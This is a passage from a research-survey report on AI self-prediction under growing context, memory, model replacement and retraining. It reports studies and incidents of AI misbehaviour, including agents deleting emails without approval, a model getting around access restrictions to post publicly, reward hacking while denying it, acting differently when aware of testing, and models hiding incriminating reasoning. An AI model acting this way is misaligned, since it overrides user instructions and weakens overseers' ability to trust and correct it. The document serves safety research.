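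In the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions improved more than its forecasts did. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. After a few contracts, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, so anyone relying on its forecasts would have missed most of the change in its behavior.

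Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model, navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's estimate of its situation from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given that estimate, minus the expected value of the move the model made. For example, suppose the activations imply an 80 percent chance that the way up is clear, and going up is worth 1 if it is clear and 0 otherwise. Going up then has an expected value of 0.8. If the model instead goes left, which has an expected value of 0.5, the gap is 0.3.

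Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The averages are less certain than these examples because the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after. Guessing among four directions would get about 25 percent. Part of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

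Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and checked which move it favored. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, which rose to 0.92 by the final quarter. On average, it changed its preference six times before settling. The researchers did not ask the model to predict its moves, but these results suggest that doing so would be hard. If a single move on a small grid is mostly undecided until the model has reasoned about it, a model asked to predict step four hundred without reasoning first has very little information to use.

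### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

A developer who cannot get a reliable forecast might look at how the model behaves in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from conversation to tool use. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another came with tools for actions such as changing a grade or transferring money. They counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call.

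| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low because it called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, not because it showed better judgment. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions reduced the problem for all five models, from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

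The tools may not be the only cause, because the versions with tools were also worded differently, naming the tools. The researchers scored single calls without carrying them out. All five models are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. An earlier study, *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), found the same kind of gap in every model it tested.

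Gupta and colleagues also examined an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call.

Neither study appears to have asked models to predict what they would do with tools. The results suggest how an honest self-prediction could fail even if a model can simulate itself. Qwen might simulate receiving a harmful request as a chat message and correctly conclude that it would refuse. With tools available, that prediction would be wrong about half the time, because Qwen had simulated a different situation. A fairer test would include the tool descriptions and the exact wording of the request in the question.

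A model's words and actions sometimes conflict within a single response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls. In 8.57 percent of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text. The rate was about 50 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 1 percent for GPT-4.1. A person who read only the text would think that the model had declined. Because the model misdescribes what it is doing at that moment, a later change of situation can't explain the error.

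Training can narrow the difference between chat and tool use, but not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on refusals written as plain text. In three cases, the training also affected whether the model called a tool, without harming its behavior on the benign requests tested. Among other models, Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite and Mistral stopped using tools even for harmless requests. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

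Training an agent on its own tasks can make it break restrictions more or less often. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model broke restrictions on its use of an API, a software interface, in 27.1 percent of 48 attempts. After training on the tasks, it broke them in 75.0 percent. A version with safety training based on its own task interactions broke them in 8.3 percent. That version completed about as much useful work as the original model, but less than the one trained only on the tasks.

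## Experiments with growing context and memory

Even when an agent's tools stay the same, its context grows as it works. Every document it opens, command it runs and message it writes adds text, and the software may also add notes from earlier jobs. When the context gets too full, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

A model responds to everything in its context, so the same weights can produce different behavior as the context changes. The engineer asks her question when the context is nearly empty, so even an accurate answer may describe only how the model behaves with so little context.

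Summaries can also leave out the rules the agent is supposed to follow. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that compaction tends to preserve the widely shared norms that safety tests cover and to erode rules specific to one deployment. An example of such a rule would be "ask me before deleting anything in this folder." Repeated summarizing makes the erosion worse because, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, stored notes gradually drift from the original record.

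### Changed answers and changed actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's opinions and actions change as its context grows. They asked a model a question, had it do a task that added text to its context, and then asked the same question again.

Some of the tasks were meant to change the model's mind. In the debate task, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince the other with a set technique, such as offering information or appealing to empathy. In the remaining tasks, which involved no deliberate persuasion, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic online. The questions in these tasks were about issues such as gun control.

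To measure stated beliefs, the researchers had the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behavior, they gave it a task in which its choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model judged which position the choice reflected. But in some cases they only asked the model which action it would take, so part of what they call behavior is self-prediction.

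The table shows how often stated beliefs and behavior shifted. The persuasion figures are for the technique of offering information.

| Task | Model | Stated belief | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Persuasion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
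| Reading | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Reading | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Research | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Research | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Research | Grok 4 | 10.8% | 24.7% |

The debate and persuasion figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked risky requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused, and moral dilemmas on which models often disagree. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had only repeated the question.

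Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that the changes in behavior align with the changes in stated belief, but in their results they call the two partly misaligned. Both descriptions fit the table, because beliefs and behavior changed in every task, but often by different amounts. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to track an agent's behavior by asking it about its beliefs again. After doing research, GPT-5 had hardly changed its stated beliefs but had changed about one in ten of its actions. After a debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs had changed more often than its actions, but the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4, so no single correction would work for both. The totals also don't show whether a model's actions changed on the same questions as its beliefs.

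Shifts are hard to trace to particular passages. In a follow-up with ten of the political questions and three conservative texts, Grok 4's answers shifted 90 percent of the time. The researchers then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, and the answers still shifted 83 to 90 percent of the time. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than the facts in it. If so, the engineer could not protect her agent's habits by removing passages about deleting files.

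### When to ask again

In the persuasion experiments, Geng and colleagues varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then stabilized, while behavior kept changing.

A second statement can therefore become outdated too. In a hypothetical example, a model's stated position changes on 50 of 100 questions by round two and doesn't change after that. Its actions change on 20 questions by round two and on 40 by round ten. Someone who asks the model at both points gets the same answers and might wrongly conclude that its behavior has stopped changing.

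Other experiments also found that models' stated views change early. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three rounds of persuasion and found that the first round usually had the largest effect. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5 percent of the belief changes in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, came after the first persuasive message. The effect of reading does not always come early. When Geng and colleagues increased the amount of reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the effect of conservative texts generally grew, while progressive texts tended to change answers early or not at all.

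How long such changes last is less clear, because Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately after the task. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) checked the agent's stance after eight unrelated exchanges. In a GPT model and a Mistral model, lasting changes of stance were more common with persuasion than without it. A Llama model showed lasting changes even without a persuasion technique.

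Asking a model more often can change its behavior. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found that a model's stated confidence declined gradually before it changed its answer, so confidence might serve as an early warning. But asking for confidence also made the models easier to persuade. Kocielnik and colleagues found with questionnaires that an answer that stays in the context can influence what the model does next.

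Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, avoid this problem by copying the context partway through a session, asking the model a question in the copy and then discarding the copy, so the question doesn't affect the original session. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly software work with coding agents, and used one of them to test 23 models. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

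A model asked for its favorite programming language might say that it has no preferences after reading filler, but name Python and explain why after hours of real debugging. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely answers about coding matched the usual assistant style. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The change often appeared by the earliest point measured, and compaction did not reliably remove it or make it worse. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change did not depend on the history of that session.

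A short reminder of the model's role, with an example of the expected kind of answer, restored the usual style in nearly all the models measured. Ding and colleagues measured how models talk about themselves, not whether they predict their own behavior correctly, so the restored answers were not necessarily more accurate. If the long session has also changed what a model does, a reminder that restores its usual self-description could hide the change.

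### Goals over long runs

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed the agent toward the other goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. An agent whose share drops from 80 percent without pressure to 60 percent with it has a score of 0.2.

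When the instructions only gave profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift was minimal with an added instruction to ignore everything else. It returned when the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then switch back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

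Transcript length does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behavior, although the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. For the engineer's model, four hundred steps of sorting documents might therefore be less risky than fifty approved deletions in a row.

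One result supports asking agents again late in a job. The researchers ran agents that had to switch goals under pressure, and asked each one at the end of the run what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated a conflicting goal in a large majority of runs. However, the agents had their own trades in context, so an outside reader of the transcript might have inferred the same goals.

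Newer models drift little under the original pressure but can pick up drift from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. But when these models continued for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving in the wrong direction. In the longest version of the goal-switching task, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model's own history could have the same effect. When the goal in the instructions changed halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one.

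In several of these runs, the models appeared to know the right goal but failed to pursue it. They put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Such a model would probably have stated its goal correctly if asked, and the drift would have gone unnoticed. Menon and colleagues also tested whether models followed the system instructions when a user message contradicted them, but the results poorly predicted which models would drift. The problem also depends on the task, since most models recovered from the inherited drift in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put patients in order.

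The evidence does not point to a fixed number of steps after which a model's self-predictions stop being reliable. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that over many turns of conversation, the gap between a model's behavior and a reference model's fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it broke down and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was.

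### Notes that last between jobs

Stored notes can affect tasks unrelated to the ones that produced them. In one example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an office assistant processes emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory software summarizes the offers as a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant answers, "You will receive £20,000," a promise nobody had authorized.

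It is hard to show that memory causes such errors, because an agent's work also changes over time. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a real Enron mailbox, violations accumulated even in a version without memory. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

To separate the two effects, the researchers saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 requests each time, without adding those requests to the memory. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without its memory and unsafely with it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note.

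Violations generally became more common as harmless notes accumulated. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the violation rate reached about 30 to 50 percent for memory systems that search widely through old notes, but stayed at about 10 to 20 percent for a system that favors recent text. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use because the researchers had selected requests that caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, violations were less common but still increased as notes accumulated.

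A second experiment tested agents that write and run code, and counted exposing passwords or other credentials as a violation. Violations rose with the amount of stored text in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none of the agents flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10 percent on one platform and 30 percent on the other, so a self-prediction accurate on one could have been wrong on the other.

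Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a monitor that examined each request together with the notes retrieved for it. It predicted 97 to 98 percent of the office assistants' violations just before they happened, although its scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms. No model could have had this information months earlier, because the notes did not yet exist.

Even notes about a user's private life can affect a model's professional work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored notes about users' habits, such as skimming novels quickly. The models then chose settings for unrelated professional tools, such as whether to run a quick or comprehensive check before merging a large product catalog. When the notes showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, the models changed 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings for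 the worse, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the notes were neutral.

These results are worst cases because the researchers had refined the scenarios to maximize the effect. Some of the notes also shared words with the tool settings. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4. Still, a model that sincerely says "I always run the full check" is unlikely to have considered how reading about someone's taste in novels might change its behavior.

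### A new model with the old records

Companies that switch an agent to a newer or cheaper model usually give the new model the old instructions and notes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* was designed to test this practice. The study asked agents to commit to a policy, then put them under pressure. Its 5,760 runs covered 12 regulated fields and three models. In three quarters of the runs, the model received the same description of itself as a rule-following assistant and the same notes about past decisions. The remaining runs left both out for comparison.

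With these records in place, replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance under pressure by 3.3 percentage points, and replacing it with DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5. Both drops were larger than chance would easily explain, though DeepSeek's only narrowly. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The records raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

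The agents' commitments revealed none of this, averaging at least 4.9 out of 5 for each model. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would have received a strong commitment both times, so asking for one would not have detected that the share of runs that broke the policy rose from 2.9 to 6.2 percent. When every agent commits, the share that commits and then breaks the policy is the same as the share that breaks it, so the commitment adds no information.

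The notes also included a first-person account of the agent refusing, in week three, a manager's request to skip a verification step. A replacement model reads this as its own history, although another model made the decision, so it might sincerely but wrongly predict that it would refuse again. The researchers tried adding a statement that the underlying model had changed but the agent's values had not, with an instruction to return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. This did not significantly change any model's compliance.

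The experiment used three short, invented notes, so it does not show what happens when an agent builds up records over months of work. The paper cites a study by Goyal and Ray that suggests the format of such records matters. Notes in a fixed format transferred reliably to a new model, while compressed free-form notes changed accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

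### The missing prediction

The model-replacement study asked agents in advance how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then checked what they did. But the question was general, and the context grew by only a scenario and one challenge to the agent's decision before the final choice. There is still no test that asks a model to predict which specific actions it will take once a large amount of text has accumulated. Geng and colleagues compared answers and actions before and after the text accumulated, and Arike and colleagues asked agents about their goals only at the end. *Me, Myself, and π* includes a task that requires a more specific prediction. It gives a model an ethical dilemma, tells it that it will soon reason through the problem step by step, and asks it to predict what its "future self" will conclude. This tests whether a model can anticipate the effect of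 its own reasoning, but not the effect of documents, tool results or other people's messages.

The missing experiment would add only one question to Geng's design. Before a debate, the researchers could tell the model the topic and the number of rounds and ask which tool it would choose at the end. They would have to ask in a separate conversation so that the prediction could not influence the choice.

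The prediction would then have to beat some simple alternatives. Since 40.6 percent of GPT-5's actions shifted after a debate, a forecaster who always predicted no change would be right about 59 percent of the time. The researchers could also ask how AI agents in general would act after such a debate, and check whether the model's forecast about itself was more accurate. They could ask the model again partway through, using a copy of the context, to measure how much asking later reduces the error.

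## Observations of deployed systems

Agents now do real work with long contexts and powerful tools, and some have done things their users told them not to do. Such an incident counts as a failed self-prediction only if there is a record of what the model said it would do, how its situation then changed, and what it did. If the model made no earlier statement, the incident shows at most that people mispredicted the model. If the situation did not change, the statement may have been wrong from the start.

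### Four incidents

The real incident closest to the engineer's deleted folder happened in early 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an autonomous agent called OpenClaw manage a low-stakes test inbox for weeks, and it had done well. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she then connected it to her larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, and she could not stop it from her phone.

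Yue suspected that the main inbox was too large. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that its size triggered compaction, and according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. That may not be the whole cause, because Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. The accounts differ on the outcome, since the database entry says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Yue had instructed the agent to "Wait for my approval", but none of the three accounts mentions a prediction by the agent.

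*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar surprise with an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access, then submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

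A general self-description such as "I follow instructions" would have been of little use here, because the model had two conflicting instructions and the description would have fit either choice. Earlier models' behavior was also misleading, because they had given up on the public submission when they could not get past the restrictions. OpenAI says its existing evaluations had not captured the new failures, but it does not report asking the model beforehand what it would do.

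METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 and other models sometimes cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring system instead of solving the problem. According to METR, models claim they would never do such a thing, because they have been trained to be safe, and then do it. This is almost exactly the kind of misprediction this report covers, but METR does not quote these claims, count them, or say which model made them before which task.

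After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. So o3 could judge a plan it had already made, which is easier than predicting that it would make one.

The general denials might have been honest. METR suggests that models may see its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and a model that thinks this way would not classify such a solution as cheating. But o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences. METR expects that the model could tell this scenario was contrived, so the result does not rule out the game explanation.

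How often o3 cheated also depended on the task. An early version cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR thinks this may be because the model could see that task's entire scoring function. A prediction by the model that it would almost never cheat, though accurate for the first set, would have been wrong in every run on that task.

In the most recent case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, having planned to release it in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it could carry on with a task without asking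 the user's permission. Both articles rely on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, and neither mentions any forecast by the model. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better than its own predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. A prediction that the next version would keep that improvement would have been wrong.

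| Case | Model's earlier statement | Change of situation | Later act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | None reported | From a test inbox to a larger real one | Deleted emails without approval, according to its user |
| OpenAI's long-running model | None reported | From shorter tasks to long unattended runs | Posted publicly against instructions |
| o3 and similar models | General denials, without wording or counts | From an abstract question to a scored task | Cheated on some tasks |
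| GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | A new version of the model | Exceeded its authorized scope in internal tests |

None of the four meets the standard. METR's report comes close, and would have met it if it had included a transcript of a conversation before the task in which o3 denied that it would cheat.

Several of these reports include statements that models made while they acted or afterward. METR found that agents accurately described their cheating in their transcripts. In one incident, OpenAI's long-running model told its user that it was working around a security check. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Such statements matter for supervision, but they don't show whether a model can predict its own behavior.

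### When a model recognizes a test

People usually check a self-prediction by testing the model, which works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. In a post on models' awareness of their circumstances, OpenAI says that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The model labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records in each of six groups of standard evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4 percent of the records from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled involved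 students asking for help with schoolwork or users informally trying out the model.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model deletes files without asking in 1 percent of the jobs it thinks are tests and 20 percent of the jobs it thinks are real. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real jobs for tests, it will delete files without asking in about 1.2 percent of tests and 19 percent of real jobs. A self-prediction of 1 percent would look accurate until the model was released. The model might have made that prediction honestly if all it knew about itself came from records of tests.

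This example probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning and found explicit mentions that its alignment was being evaluated in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2 percent on tests for cheating, and 0.018 percent of real conversations. These figures could be too low, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

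Newer models still recognize when they are being tested, and may do so more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often recognized the tests and partly because Apollo had only three days to run them.

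OpenAI reported that Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol in simulated coding work. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was about 57 percent, so openly stated recognition of the evaluations does not explain the improvement. Recognition that the models did not state could still explain it, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the card uses only three evaluations to compare how often the two models reason about their grading.

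Two sets of tests gave opposite results on whether Astra is more careful than Sol. When OpenAI had the models run into an access restriction or a similar warning, Sol tried to find a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra completed an unauthorized attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. If Astra had described itself as better than Sol at respecting limits, the first result would have supported that description and the second would have contradicted it.

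In one comparison from the institute's tests, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Anyone asking whether the model would go beyond its assignment would therefore need to specify the instructions it will have.

Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much less alarming. But the institute notes that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their assignments. Such a model could honestly predict that it would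 never attack a real system, then attack one that it mistook for a simulation. To predict its behavior, a model therefore has to predict what it will believe about its situation as well as how it will act on that belief.

### Forecasting a release without asking the model

Developers can avoid many of the cues that reveal a test by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations that users held with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for kinds of misbehavior such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers apply the same checks to its real conversations and compare the rates.

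GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of these simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though the forecasts incorporated a change that the researchers made to the method after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

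The simulation's forecasts were good at ranking behaviors by how common they were. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures differences as ratios. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, a baseline that self-predictions would also need to beat. Many rates hardly changed between the two releases, which made this a strong baseline. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline for eight.

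The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that only the surrounding software differed. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seemed to come from the software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without the difference in software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

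A small difference in the software apparently changed how often the same model did something by a factor of about 20. This makes self-prediction harder, because a model asked about its future conduct would usually know less about that software than the researchers did.

The method is harder to apply to agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. They instead had another model simulate the tool results, giving it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of past tool results. They then asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of this information, and 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it.

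When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The simulation also started from the final turn, with everything before it copied from earlier models' work. It can therefore show what Astra would do with that history, but not what history Astra would have created over six hours.

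All these forecasts come from running the model, not from asking it to predict its own behavior. Asking would take little extra work. Before release, the researchers could have asked GPT-5.4 how often it would do each of the 20 things, then scored its answers, the simulation and the previous model's rates against the same measurements. This would test self-prediction in real use, where it is most needed. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the model's answers would be the least accurate of the three.

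### What incident reports leave out

Watching systems in use reveals behavior that nobody had thought to ask about, and these failures can supply questions for later self-predictions. Calculator hacking, in which a model pretends to search the web while doing arithmetic, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and probably nobody would have asked a model beforehand how often it would do this. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have caught it before release. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, and says that improving on them led to safer behavior in use.

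Incident reports can't show how often self-predictions are accurate, even if they include the model's earlier prediction, because people mostly write reports when something goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each predict that they will ask before deleting anything, and 990 of them do. A database of incidents would contain ten false predictions and no true ones. Measuring accuracy would require keeping the predictions from all 1,000 agents.

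Testing such predictions would require many jobs, because serious misbehavior is rare in ordinary work. Astra received 34 serious flags in those 54,218 simulated tasks and Sol received 73, so a prediction of no serious flags would have been right for nearly every task with either model.

A single incident is also weak evidence about a prediction that allows for exceptions. One post outside the company refutes "I will never post outside the company" but is compatible with "I would do that in one run out of a thousand". When OpenAI replayed some situations where its long-running model had misbehaved, it cautioned that the model might not take the same action each time, partly because of randomness. Yue's agent might have waited for approval if she had run it again on the same inbox.

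## Retraining: when self-descriptions lag and how to keep them current

Suppose the engineer's model gets an update a month after she deployed it. The new version may delete files more or less readily than the old one, and it may also give a different answer to her question about deleting files. The same training can change both, but the new answer may not match the new behavior. Researchers can study this problem more cleanly than those caused by long tasks or full contexts, because they control the training and can question and test a model before and after it.

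### Self-ratings after harmful training

Some of the clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, induced it in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning the models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code, a step they call realignment.

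At each stage, they sent the model 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and a judge model rated the most harmful of the ten responses. They also asked the model to place itself on scales such as harmless to harmful, using questions that contained no examples of its behavior. It had to pick a label, give a number, rate its agreement, or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two labels. Both measures run from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The table averages them over the three sizes.

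| Training data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After realignment | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After harmful training | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After realignment | 0.24 | 0.23 |

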